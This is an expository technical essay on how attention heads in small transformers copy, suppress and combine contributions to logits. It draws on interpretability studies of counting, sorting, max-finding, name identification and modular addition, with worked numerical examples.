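In a one-layer language model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 were significantly copying by this measure, which matched their inspection of the tables. The calculation takes little compute because moving the last matrix in the product to the front leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, so a 64 by 64 matrix can replace the 50,000 by 50,000 one.

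They also warn that a high score doesn't prove that a head copies every token. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so a few large positive entries can outweigh negative ones. Suppose attending to A adds 3 to A's logit and subtracts 3 from B's, while attending to B adds 1 to A's and subtracts 1 from B's. The eigenvalues are 2 and 0, which gives a perfect score of 1, but the head raises A and lowers B even when it attends to B.

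The score can also change without any change in the predictions. A head whose matrix has rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) scores 1. Subtracting 5 from every entry gives (0, −5) and (−5, 0), with eigenvalues 5 and −5 and a score of 0. Since the attention weights sum to one, the subtraction lowers both logits by 5 and doesn't change the probabilities. Subtracting each row's average before computing the eigenvalues removes this ambiguity, so both matrices score 1.

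The score also ignores the QK circuit, so it gives tokens the head never attends to the same weight as tokens it always attends to.

### Competition for attention

A head's attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends more to one token attends less to the others. A token can therefore weaken another token's effect on the prediction by taking attention away from it, even if its own contribution to the head's output does not oppose the other token's.

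The models that Gross and colleagues trained rely on this to find the largest number. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.44, whatever the current token is. If a sequence contains 40, 39 and two much smaller numbers, 40 gets about 77% of the attention and 39 gets about 23%. The head copies both numbers in those proportions. With the average gap of 21.7 between diagonal and other entries in the OV table, 40 leads 39 by 21.7 × (0.77 − 0.23), or about 12. This lead comes from the difference in attention, since the OV table doesn't encode that 40 is larger than 39. If the sequence is 40, 39, 39, 39, the three copies of 39 together get 47% of the attention and the lead shrinks to about 1.5.

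The same competition weakens a head that lowers tokens. The colour head lowers two colours by 2 each, with an attention weight of 0.4 on each. If it spread its attention evenly over ten colours, it would lower each by only 0.5.

Attending to BOS, the special token at the start of the sequence, also lets a head write almost nothing. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models, locate an earlier copy of the current token and copy the token that came after it. If there is no earlier copy, they attend to BOS instead, which keeps their attention off the other tokens.

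### Why fixed token-pair rules are not enough

Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer model without MLP layers as a direct path plus a collection of skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram is a three-token rule that raises or lowers the logit of a particular next token when a particular source token appeared earlier and the current token also matches. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the logit of "mind" goes up.

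A head can't separately set how much each rule raises or lowers a token. It multiplies an attention weight by a row of the OV table, and only the attention weight depends on the current token. Suppose a head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". It has to attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and the row for "keep" has to raise both "mind" and "bay". So the head also raises "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often saw such side effects, which they call bugs. The direct path can correct some of them, since it can raise "mind" and lower "bay" whenever the current token is "in".

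For the same reason, one head can't raise a possible next token after one current token and lower it after another if the head attends to the same source both times. The current token changes the size of the source's contribution but not its sign. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes preliminary experiments with small one-layer models trained on more of these conflicting rules than they had heads. The models spread each rule over at least two heads, some raising and some lowering the same logits, so the errors partly cancelled. One head's contributions can therefore look wrong or pointless until the other heads' are added.

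The description in terms of rules has a deeper problem if each rule is supposed to add a fixed amount whenever its tokens are present, because the weight on a source token depends on every other token the head could attend to. This dependence, which Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote, allows a one-layer model to compute things that no set of fixed rules can.

Suppose the model reads one of four sequences and has to answer "warm" or "cool":

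- very hot ? → warm
- very cold ? → cool
- not hot ? → cool
- not cold ? → warm

Under fixed rules, the earlier words "very", "not", "hot" and "cold" add fixed amounts $v$, $n$, $h$ and $c$ to the lead of "warm" over "cool". The current token is always "?", so the direct path adds a constant $k$. The two sequences with the answer "warm" require $v + h + k > 0$ and $n + c + k > 0$, so $v + n + h + c + 2k$ must be positive. The other two require $v + c + k < 0$ and $n + h + k < 0$, which would make the same sum negative, so no choice of amounts gives the right answer for all four sequences.

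A single attention head fails too. Its normalising total is always positive, and multiplying the lead by that total leaves a sum with one term per token, which leads to the same contradiction. But two heads in one layer can do it. One handles the sequences with "very". If "not" is present, this head attends to it and writes nothing; otherwise it attends to "hot" or "cold". The other head does the reverse.

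| Sequence | Head for "very" | Head for "not" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| very hot ? | attends to "hot", warm +5 | attends to "very", writes nothing | warm |
| very cold ? | attends to "cold", cool +5 | attends to "very", writes nothing | cool |
| not hot ? | attends to "not", writes nothing | attends to "hot", cool +5 | cool |
| not cold ? | attends to "not", writes nothing | attends to "cold", warm +5 | warm |

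In the OV table of the head for "not", "hot" raises "cool". This makes sense only if the reader knows that "very" takes the attention away from "hot" whenever "very" is present. So to understand the tables, a reader has to consider their entries together and know which tokens occur together in the data.

Training can produce this kind of solution. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer, two-head model that has to identify which pair of tokens from 1 to 4 appears in a sequence, with repeats allowed. Each head attends almost entirely to one token, chosen by a fixed order of preference. One head prefers 2, then 3, then 4, then 1, and the other prefers 1, then 4, then 3, then 2. If the pair is 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 if 2 were present, so it raises only the pairs that contain 3 and not 2. The second head attends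 to 4 and raises the pairs that contain 4 and not 1. Only the pair of 3 and 4 gets a positive contribution from both heads. Each head's output thus depends on tokens it doesn't attend to, because their absence determines where it attends. A single head with at least four dimensions also solved the task, so the second head is not strictly necessary.

### Two heads that name the person mentioned once

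In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained models on a task that requires copying one name and ruling out another. Each sequence consists of a start token (BOS), three names and a marker called MID. The third name repeats one of the first two, and the model must predict the other name. For example, after BOS, John, Mary, John, MID, the answer is Mary.

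The vocabulary has eight tokens: six names, BOS and MID. The residual stream has a width of 8. The model has no MLP layers or LayerNorm, so each logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the direct path and the heads. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so a perfect result shows that the model can represent the task but doesn't test whether it generalises to new sequences.

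A model with no heads gives each name a probability of 16.7%. With one head, it gives about 50% to each of the two people in the sequence. That head's OV table has a large positive diagonal and small negative entries elsewhere. From MID, the head attends about equally to the first two names, which always include each person once, so it raises both by about the same amount.

A simplified head whose attention depends only on position and whose table treats all names alike shows the difficulty. If the diagonal is positive, attention to the third name promotes the wrong person. If it is negative, attention to either of the first two names can push the right person below the four people who aren't mentioned. Attending only to the third name and suppressing it would rule out one person but leave five tied, which is worse than a tie between two.

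With two heads, each half as wide, the model has the same number of parameters and reaches 100%. Adhikari split the final residual stream by component and compared each head's output with the directions for the right and wrong names. One head, the additive head, writes roughly "correct plus incorrect". The other, the contrastive head, writes roughly "correct minus incorrect". In round numbers, which are invented here, the sum works like this:

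| Component | Right name | Wrong name | Each absent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive head | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Contrastive head | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **+6** | **0** | **0** |

The two heads have the same roles as head 0 and head 1 in the example with Ann, Bob and Cid. The additive head scores both mentioned names above the unmentioned ones, and the contrastive head separates the two by cancelling the wrong name's score.

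The trained heads are less tidy. Adhikari notes that the contrastive head's output also has components along the right name alone and along the sum of the two names, and calls the analysis "not foolproof". Adhikari also examines the eigenvalues of the two OV tables, and describes the additive head as simply copying what it attends to. Half of the contrastive head's eigenvalues are real and positive, so it isn't just a copying head with the sign reversed. The rest are complex with negative real parts, which Adhikari interprets as subtracting from the other name's logit, along with some further transformation. The eigenvalues cover all eight tokens, including BOS and MID, and leave out position embeddings, so they can't show exactly what the head does to names.

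#### What the attention maps can show

Averaged over sequences, the contrastive head attends to the third name and to the person mentioned once. Adhikari takes this to mean that the head finds the right person dynamically. But in a one-layer model, a name's attention score depends only on the name, its position and the current token. After "Ann, Bob", the ratio of attention between those two positions is the same whether the third name is Ann or Bob, so the head can't switch its preference between them according to which one is repeated.

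Competition between positions can still make a head seem to favor the person mentioned once when its attention is averaged over sequences. Suppose, ignoring BOS and MID, that each mention of Ann gets nine times as much attention as each mention of Bob, wherever they appear. In the sequence Ann, Bob, Ann, the three positions get 47%, 5% and 47%. In Bob, Ann, Bob, they get 9%, 82% and 9%. On average, the person mentioned once gets 44% and each mention of the other gets 28%, even though Bob, the right answer in the first sequence, gets only 5% there. An averaged map is therefore weak evidence of how the head distributes attention in any single sequence.

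Adhikari also gave every name the same averaged embedding to test how much the heads depend on position. The additive head's attention looked the same as before, so it mainly follows position. The contrastive head attended mostly to the third name. A model trained without position embeddings reached only about 70% accuracy, and its two heads had similar attention patterns instead of separate roles.

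#### Two layers with one head each

Adding a second layer removes the restriction on attention, because the head in that layer can use the first layer's output. Adhikari trained a two-layer model with one head per layer. In the first layer, how much the third name attends to each of the first two depends on which one it repeats, so information about the repeat is available to the second layer.

To find out how the second head uses the first head's output, Adhikari removed that output from the second head's query, value and key inputs, one at a time. Removing it from the query, which represents what the current position should attend to, lowered accuracy by about 100 percentage points. Removing it from the value, the information the head moves, lowered accuracy by about 93 points. Removing it from the key, which determines how well each source position matches the query, lowered accuracy by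 only 27 points. According to the paper's abstract, the layers interact mainly through queries and keys, but these results suggest queries and values.

### Suppression compared with what?

Whether a head counts as suppressing a token depends on the baseline. When the colour head attends fully to a colour, it subtracts 5 from that colour's logit. A head that instead added 5 to the logit of every other token would give the same probabilities. The colour head's table has a negative diagonal and no positive entries, while the other head's table has no negative entries.

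A head can also lower a token's logit by the same amount wherever it attends. If every row of its table has −8 in the BOS column, the head lowers the BOS logit by 8 on every input, because its attention weights sum to one. This part of its output works like a bias. The head's effect on a token varies with what it attends to only if the rows differ in that token's column.

Whether a head raises or lowers a token's logit also depends on the ablation used to measure its effect. Suppose a copying head adds 5 to Ann's logit at full attention and gives Ann a weight of 0.5 on average, so it adds 2.5 on average. On one input the weight is 0.2, so the head adds 1. This raises Ann's logit by 1 compared with removing the head, but lowers it by 1.5 compared with replacing the head's output with its average.

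The name model shows why the rivals have to include more than one token. Suppose a head contributes +3 to the right name and −3 to the wrong one. If it contributes 0 to the absent names, it has suppressed the wrong name. If it also contributes −3 to the absent names, it has only promoted the right name, by 6 relative to every other name. Both cases give the same "correct minus incorrect" pattern, so comparing the head's output with the directions of only those two names can't distinguish the two cases.

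## Adding partial answers in models that count, sort and do arithmetic

A copying head can only raise the scores of tokens in the input, and many answers don't appear there. For example, the number of distinct symbols in a sequence isn't one of the symbols. A model has to produce such an answer by adding contributions that, taken separately, are incomplete or even favor a wrong answer.

Suppose the possible answers are #1 to #10. A constant part of the model gives the count $n$ a score of $-n^2$, which favours low counts, and each distinct symbol adds $2n$, which favours high ones. With $k$ distinct symbols, the total is

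$$-n^2 + 2kn = k^2 - (n-k)^2$$

The term $k^2$ is the same for every answer, so the softmax ignores it, and the rest is highest at $n = k$. With three distinct symbols, the sum looks like this:

| Contribution | #1 | #2 | #3 | #4 | #5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant part | −1 | −4 | −9 | −16 | −25 |
| First symbol | +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 | +10 |
| Second symbol | +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 | +10 |
| Third symbol | +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 | +10 |
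| **Logit** | **5** | **8** | **9** | **8** | **5** |

The constant part is highest at #1, and each symbol's contribution is highest at the largest available count, so no contribution is highest at #3. Each symbol moves the peak of the total up by one.

### Counting distinct symbols

The model in Bau Lab's counting puzzle reads symbols from a to j and gives its answer at the ANS marker. It has two layers of four heads each and no MLP layers, LayerNorm or position embeddings, so each count's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the direct path and the eight heads. Eric Enouen's solution, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, shows that the ten symbols are split among the four heads in the second layer. Each of these heads shifts the count logits up by about one for every symbol in its group that is present.

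| Second-layer head | Symbols it counts | What changes when they are present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | It attends to b instead of BOS |
| 1 | f | It attends to f instead of g, d or h |
| 2 | a, d, g, h | It reads a longer record of which have appeared |
| 3 | c, e, i, j | It attends less to BOS |

For the sequence b a a h c b e a c b, the four heads would shift the count by 1, 0, 2 and 2, which adds up to the right answer, 5.

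To test this division, Enouen replaced each head's output with an average. When the input contained symbols from that head's group, accuracy fell to 0%, and the predicted count dropped by roughly the number of distinct symbols from the group. When the input contained none of them, accuracy stayed at 100%. The same pattern held for all four heads.

This result suggests that the average was close to what each head writes when its symbols are absent. A random sequence of ten symbols contains b about 65% of the time, so an average over random sequences would already include much of the shift for b and would probably make the count too high when b is missing.

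#### Detecting a symbol once, however often it appears

In the first layer, b attends only to itself or BOS, and no other symbol attends to b, so the vector at b's position stays distinctive. In the second layer, head 0 attends only to b if b is present and only to BOS if it isn't. The difference between the head's outputs in the two cases raises the count by one.

Repeats of b don't raise the count further, because attention weights sum to one. Three copies of b share the attention and write nearly the same vector, so together they contribute about as much as one copy. Head 1 treats f similarly, although f also picks up some information from other symbols in the first layer.

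For a, d, g and h, the model first builds a record of which have appeared. Each first-layer head tracks one of these symbols. Once the symbol has appeared, the head attends fully to it from every later position that doesn't hold b or f, and marks its presence there. The last position without b or f therefore has a complete record, which head 2 in the second layer reads. Accuracy was 100% when Enouen forced head 2 to attend to that position, but 0.2% when he forced it to attend to the first position without b or f instead.

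#### Raising the count by weakening BOS

Head 3 counts c, e, i and j less directly. Attending to BOS adds evidence for a low count, even though BOS is never a correct answer. Each of the four symbols reduces that evidence, which raises the predicted count.

The first-layer heads write information about these symbols at the ANS position, where the second layer forms its query. Each symbol adds a vector that points almost exactly opposite to the usual query (its cosine similarity to the reversed query is about 0.98), so the query shrinks with each symbol. The query's score against BOS is 19.2 when none of the four symbols is present, and falls to 11.6 with one, 8.9 with two, 6.3 with three and 3.6 with all four.

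In the simplified sum, suppose full attention to BOS adds $-8n$ to the logit of count $n$. If one symbol lowers the attention weight from 1 to 0.75, the contribution becomes $-6n$. The logit changes by $+2n$, just as if the symbol had added $+2n$ directly.

The first symbol lowers the measured score by 7.6, and each later one lowers it by about 2.7. Equal shifts in the count don't require equal steps in the score, because the softmax is nonlinear. When BOS has almost all the attention, its score can fall a long way before its weight changes much, which may explain the large first step.

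Direct logit attribution would show this effect as a smaller contribution from BOS. Splitting head 3's output by source position wouldn't reveal that c caused the change, because c acted on the query. Finding that out requires following the first layer's output into the second layer's attention scores, as Enouen did.

### Picking the largest number

Bau Lab's puzzle *Max of List* (2026) is about finding the largest number in a list. The answer is in the input, so a model can solve the task by attending to the right token and copying it. The puzzle has two attention-only models, both 100% accurate. One has a single layer and reads numbers from 0 to 9. The other has two layers and reads numbers from 0 to 99, each split into two digit tokens, so it has to combine a number's digits before it can compare numbers.

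*April 2026 Puzzle 1(a)*, an anonymous set of working notes, examines attention in the one-layer model. On 10,000 examples, one of the model's four heads gave about 99% of its attention to positions holding the largest digit. The other three gave between 56% and 100% of theirs to special tokens. The notes propose that the head attending to the largest digit copies it, but leave testing this for later. The attention figures can't confirm it, because they show only where the head reads from and would be the same if another component produced the answer from that head's output.

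There is much stronger evidence that attention selects the largest number and the model then copies it in the 151 models that Gross and colleagues trained on sequences of four numbers. Removing the part of the attention scores that depends on position barely changed the models' average accuracy, so the order of the numbers hardly matters. The direct path also contributes very little. The models copy numbers up to about 6 unreliably, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.014% of sequences.

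Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs of how accurate the models are. The simplest proof is to run a model on all 16.8 million possible sequences, which gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof relies on the logits being sums. As in the example with "warm" and "cool", multiplying the right answer's lead by the softmax's normalising total leaves a sum with one term per position. If the largest number and the last number are fixed, the lead is smallest when every remaining position holds the same most harmful number. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers, with some allowance for position.

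This proof guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, compared with the true 99.92%, and needs about four million times less arithmetic. Even shorter proofs guarantee about 70% at best. They save work by taking the worst case for different parts of the sum separately, such as the direct path and the OV circuit, even if those worst cases never occur on the same input. When the researchers approximated each weight matrix separately, they had to assume that all the small errors combined in the worst possible way, and the resulting proof guaranteed almost nothing.

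### Sorting by position in the list

A model can sort a list by repeatedly attending to the smallest number larger than the one it has just written, and copying it. Qi and Zhong found this method in a one-layer, one-head model that sorts ten distinct numbers from 0 to 14. It passed a test on every possible set of numbers.

The method breaks down when numbers can repeat, because the next number may equal the current one. Qi and Zhong found a different method in a model that sorts lists of up to ten digits, with repeats, and outputs all the positions at once. Each position can attend to the whole list but doesn't see the sorted digits before it. The score of a possible digit $x$ at place $k$, counting from zero, is

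$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \min(0,\, a_i - x) + (k + 0.5)\,x$$

where the $a_i$ are the digits in the list. Each digit in the list lowers the scores of all digits larger than itself, by an amount that grows with the distance. BOS adds the last term, which favours larger digits. For the middle digit of the list 7, 2, 5, where $k$ is 1, the contributions are:

| Contribution | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
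| 2 in the list | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| 5 in the list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 7 in the list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| BOS | +3 | +4.5 | +6 | +7.5 | +9 | +10.5 | +12 |
| **Total** | **3** | **3.5** | **4** | **4.5** | **4** | **3.5** | **2** |

The total peaks at $x = 5$. Moving from $x$ to $x + 1$ subtracts one point for every list digit that is $x$ or smaller, while BOS adds $k + 0.5$ points. The total therefore rises until $k + 1$ of the list digits are $x$ or smaller, which happens when $x$ reaches the digit that belongs in place $k$. If BOS adds $0.5x$ instead of $1.5x$, the peak moves to 2, and if it adds $2.5x$, the peak moves to 7.

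The trained model matches this formula up to scaling and shifts that don't change the answer. It attends about equally to the digits 0 to 8, and its attention to BOS, relative to those digits, grows almost linearly with the place in the list. It attends less to 9, but this doesn't change the answer, because no digit is larger than 9 and the formula gives 9 no effect. The model doesn't use this method for the first place in the sorted list, where it simply gives smaller digits more attention.

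In a million further tests, Qi and Zhong found two lists that this model sorted wrongly. One contained a single 0 and seven 9s, and the model put a 5 in second place. According to the formula, the total for that place rises by only 0.5 per digit from 0 to 9, so a small error in the shape of the contributions could create a false peak at a digit in between.

A third model sorted lists with repeats one number at a time and could see the numbers it had already written. It was less accurate, scoring 96.8% on a harder set of lists. Its attention looked like a mixture of the two methods. When Qi and Zhong made the query ignore the previous number, which left only the second method, accuracy rose to 100%. The extra information had apparently led the model towards a method that was easier to start learning but harder to get right.

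### Dividing the numbers between two heads

A sorting model with two attention heads can split the copying between them. In 2023 Callum McDougall set a puzzle about a one-layer model of this kind. One head mainly copies numbers between about 28 and 37, and the other copies most of the rest.

The copying in that model is slightly lopsided. Attending to a number raises that number most, but it also raises numbers just below it a little and lowers numbers just above it. This corrects some mistakes in attention. Suppose the next number should be 20, but the head gives 20 a weight of 0.45 and 22 a weight of 0.55. With invented values for the OV circuit, the sum is:

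| Attended number | Weight | At full attention (20, 22) | Contribution (20, 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | (+10, −3) | (+4.5, −1.35) |
| 22 | 0.55 | (+3, +10) | (+1.65, +5.5) |
| **Total** | | | **(+6.15, +4.15)** |

The model gets the right answer even though it attends more to the wrong number.

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, followed models of this kind through training. Their standard model sorts ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50. Early in training, its two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. The ranges later separated until each head covered its own blocks, and a measure of the model's complexity fell as this happened. The heads also separated, though less cleanly, when the model was trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The researchers conclude that dividing the numbers between the heads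 is a simpler solution than having both cover the same ones.

The heads divided the numbers into smaller blocks when neighbouring numbers in the sorted training lists were closer together. The researchers suggest that a head has to give the next number clearly more attention than the one after it, so its attention scores have to fall steeply from one number to the next. Over a short block, the scores can fall steeply without covering a very large range. This argument assumes that the scores fall in a straight line, which is only approximately true. Still, the product of average steepness and average gap stayed almost constant while the average gap varied by a factor of about ten.

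The solution was less reliable where the training data had few examples. The average loss was 0.037 in a part of the attention table that covered 28% of training cases, but 0.58 in a part that covered 0.25% because it applied only to unusually large gaps.

When the average gap was about 2.2 instead of 4.7, the two heads ended up dividing the work differently, with one copying all the numbers and the other suppressing the numbers it attended to. Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average didn't change accuracy, but it raised the loss slightly and made the predictions less confident. Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that the suppressing head helps the copying head by making the right answer stand out more.

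That benefit must come from differences in the two heads' attention or from other entries in their OV tables, because suppression alone can't produce it. If both heads attended to the numbers in the same proportions, and the suppressing head's OV table were a smaller, reversed copy of the copying head's, the suppressing head would only shrink every lead that the copying head created. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

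### Addition with waves

The slopes that work for counting and sorting fail when the possible answers form a cycle. In addition modulo 113, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. As the sum increases, the answer rises to 112 and then returns to 0. A contribution shaped like a repeating wave can handle this return.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer with four heads and 512 MLP neurons does this. It reads $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and gives a logit to each possible answer $c$ from 0 to 112. That logit is approximately

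$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

where $k$ is the frequency of a wave, meaning how many times it repeats over the 113 answers, and $\alpha_k$ is its strength. If $c$ is the right answer, $a + b - c$ is either 0 or 113. Every wave completes a whole number of cycles over that distance, so every cosine equals 1. At a wrong answer the waves are at different points in their cycles, and their values partly cancel.

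The model can compute this sum because of two trigonometric identities. The first separates the answer from the inputs:

$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big) = \cos\big(w_k(a+b)\big)\cos(w_k c) + \sin\big(w_k(a+b)\big)\sin(w_k c)$$

The values $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ never change for a given answer, so fixed weights from the neurons to the logits can hold them. The model only has to compute the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$ for each frequency. The second identity gives the cosine in terms of the separate inputs, and a similar one gives the sine. With $\theta = w_k a$ and $\phi = w_k b$, it is

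$$\cos(\theta + \phi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\phi - \sin\theta\,\sin\phi$$

The embeddings supply the sines and cosines of $a$ and $b$, and the attention and MLP layers multiply them. Adding a contribution from $a$ to a contribution from $b$ can't produce these products. After the multiplication, the remaining computation is a sum over frequencies.

#### Why several waves work better than one

The model mainly uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows what each frequency contributes to five possible answers to 50 + 80, assuming every wave has a strength of 1.

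| Frequency | 17 (right) | 18 | 25 | 33 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| **First three** | **3.00** | **−0.31** | **0.83** | **2.30** | **2.33** |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 | −0.37 |
| **All five** | **5.00** | **−1.97** | **1.40** | **2.59** | **1.03** |

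The wave with frequency 14 gives 25 almost the same value as the correct answer, 17, but the wave with frequency 35 gives 25 almost the lowest possible value. After three waves, 72 has the highest total of any wrong answer, and the last two waves lower that total.

With only the first wave, the right answer scores about 0.002 higher than the highest-scoring of the 112 wrong answers. This lead grows to 0.05 with two waves, 0.67 with three, and 2.41 with all five. The waves' strengths scale the lead. If each of the five had a strength of 6, the lead would be about 14.5, and the right answer would be about two million times as likely as the closest wrong one.

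If the model used all 56 distinct frequencies at equal strength, the right answer would score 56 and the cancellation would leave every wrong answer at exactly −0.5. A few well-spread frequencies are enough to give the right answer a clearly higher score than the rest.

#### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

The formula with five frequencies explains 95% of the variation in the model's logits. Nanda and colleagues also found the waves in the weights. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple function of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation. Each of these neurons affects the logits almost entirely through waves of its own frequency. These neurons therefore form groups by frequency, and each group supplies one row of a sum like the one in the table.

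Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits was slightly harmful. When the researchers removed the ten directions carrying the five cosines and sines from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

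The model memorised its training data, 30% of the possible pairs, before it used this method. It began to answer new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement called grokking. The waves had been growing for thousands of passes by then, but the memorised contributions were still part of the sum. Test performance improved suddenly when weight decay removed them.

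#### Extensions and disagreements

Later work confirmed that waves matter in modular addition, but not that every network combines them in this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which changing the training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. The number of waves also varies. One-layer transformers used a handful of frequencies, while networks with a single MLP layer and no attention used about half as many frequencies as there are possible answers. With 113 possible answers, that would be all 56 frequencies. The paper also cites a proof that the wave solution maximises the margin, which is the difference between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score for weights of a given size. This helps explain why a penalty on large weights would favour the wave solution.

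Nanda and colleagues did not explain why training finds these waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses this question for two-layer fully connected networks, which are simpler than transformers because they have no attention. It attributes the waves to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which some parts of a randomly initialised network start with an advantage and come to dominate during training.

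*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends this account from addition to other operations on a finite set, such as applying one rearrangement of a list after another. Matrices replace the rotations, and multiplying them replaces adding angles. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) studies sums of up to five numbers and also finds waves, but its theory covers a simplified network. The paper says a full theoretical account of how transformers perform the task is still missing.

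Other arithmetic is harder to explain than addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) examines modular subtraction, multiplication and polynomials, and notes that not all of these operations have a known formula to compare the weights with. A few frequencies dominate in models that add, but in models that multiply, the weights are often biased towards either cosines or sines instead, so the sum used to explain addition doesn't carry over directly.

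## Ruling out answers that the context has made invalid

In some tasks, the context rules out some answers before it determines the right one. In Othello, for example, a player can't move to an occupied square. The constant penalty that works for structural tokens such as PAD would fail here, because the same square can be a legal move in another game.

Ruling out answers in this way, or elimination, can determine a prediction by itself. If only six tokens are plausible and they are equally likely, lowering the scores of four far enough raises the probability of each of the other two from one sixth to one half, and lowering the scores of five leaves only one plausible token.

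### Letters that have just appeared

Some of the simplest examples come from three attention-only models with 5,000 to 10,000 parameters. Their task is to continue a 24-letter sequence that consists of a random block of six letters, such as ABCDEF, written four times. Two of the models have one layer and the third has two, with four heads per layer and no biases or LayerNorm. One of the single-layer models also has "smeared keys", which let a head find a letter by the letter that came before it.

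If the six letters are all different, elimination alone can solve this task, because the next letter is always the one missing from the last five. After ABCDEFABC, the last five letters are E, F, A, B and C, which leaves D.

The trained models use a weaker form of this method. In all three, the direct path has a copying score very close to −1, so the current letter lowers its own logit. In the model with smeared keys, two of the heads also attend to the last few letters and have copying scores fairly close to −1. Together with the direct path, they lower the logits of about three recent letters, including the current one. The other two heads copy the letter five places back, which is the right answer, so elimination supplements copying in this model.

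The models' developer called the suppressing heads "anti-induction heads". The term more often refers to heads in larger language models that attend to the same token as an induction head but lower its logit instead of raising it. After "Barack Obama … Barack", for example, such a head attends to "Obama" and lowers its logit. This behaviour is closely related to copy suppression in GPT-2 Small. The heads in the letter models are less selective, since they lower the logits of recent letters whatever came before them.

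This suppression is a mistake when a letter does appear twice in a row. After reading the weights, the developer predicted that the models would do badly on sequences such as AABBCC, and they did. The average loss rose from 1.24 to 2.31 in the model with smeared keys, and from 1.40 to 2.31 in the two-layer model. These sequences follow the rules of the task, but only about one random block in 17,576 consists of three such pairs, which is about 150 of the 2.56 million sequences used in training. A random letter matches the one before it only once in 26 times, so a penalty on repeats is usually right.

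The penalty may not explain the whole increase in loss. In AABBCC, an A can precede either A or B, so a head that looks for earlier copies of the current letter finds conflicting examples. Separating the two causes would require removing the suppressing components and measuring the loss again.

The developer guessed that elimination is useful here because the models have four heads for only six candidate letters. Ruling out three of six equally likely tokens doubles the probability of each remaining token, while ruling out three of 50,000 changes almost nothing. No experiment tested this guess by varying the number of heads or letters. The number of plausible candidates probably matters more than the size of the vocabulary. A large language model may have 50,000 tokens but only two likely names for the next word, so making one of them less likely would decide the answer.

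### Leaving only the unused tokens

In the *set complement task*, which *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* uses to study one-layer attention-only models, elimination is the whole problem. The input is a list of different tokens, with no special tokens, and the model has to spread its probability evenly over the tokens that are missing. If the vocabulary has $v$ tokens and the input contains $s$ of them, the perfect answer is

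$$p(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \text{ is in the input} \\ \dfrac{1}{v-s} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Consider a single head that spreads its attention evenly over the input and lowers a token's logit by $P$ at full attention. It lowers each used token by $P/s$. If all the tokens start level, keeping the used tokens' combined probability at or below 1% requires

$$P \ge s \,\ln\!\left(\frac{99\,s}{v-s}\right)$$

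For a vocabulary of 20 tokens, the requirement grows quickly:

| Tokens already used | Tokens left | Penalty needed on each used token | Penalty needed at full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 19 | 1 | 7.5 | 143 |

A longer list dilutes the head's attention, as with the colour head, and leaves more wrong answers to suppress for each right one. Elimination is therefore hardest for this head when only one answer is left, which is also when elimination is most informative. Extra heads can share the work, and a normalisation step after the head can offset some of the dilution by enlarging small differences.

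A model that rules out used answers can appear to remember earlier pairs. *Can a Tiny Transformer Learn to Remember?*, a student's web page, describes a one-layer, one-head model that reads pairs of numbers from 1 to 5. Each sequence pairs every input number with a different output number, and the model has to predict the outputs. The last output is always the one unused number, so it can be found by elimination, and the model predicted it correctly 100% of the time. No input appeared twice in the training sequences, so there was never an earlier pair to recall.

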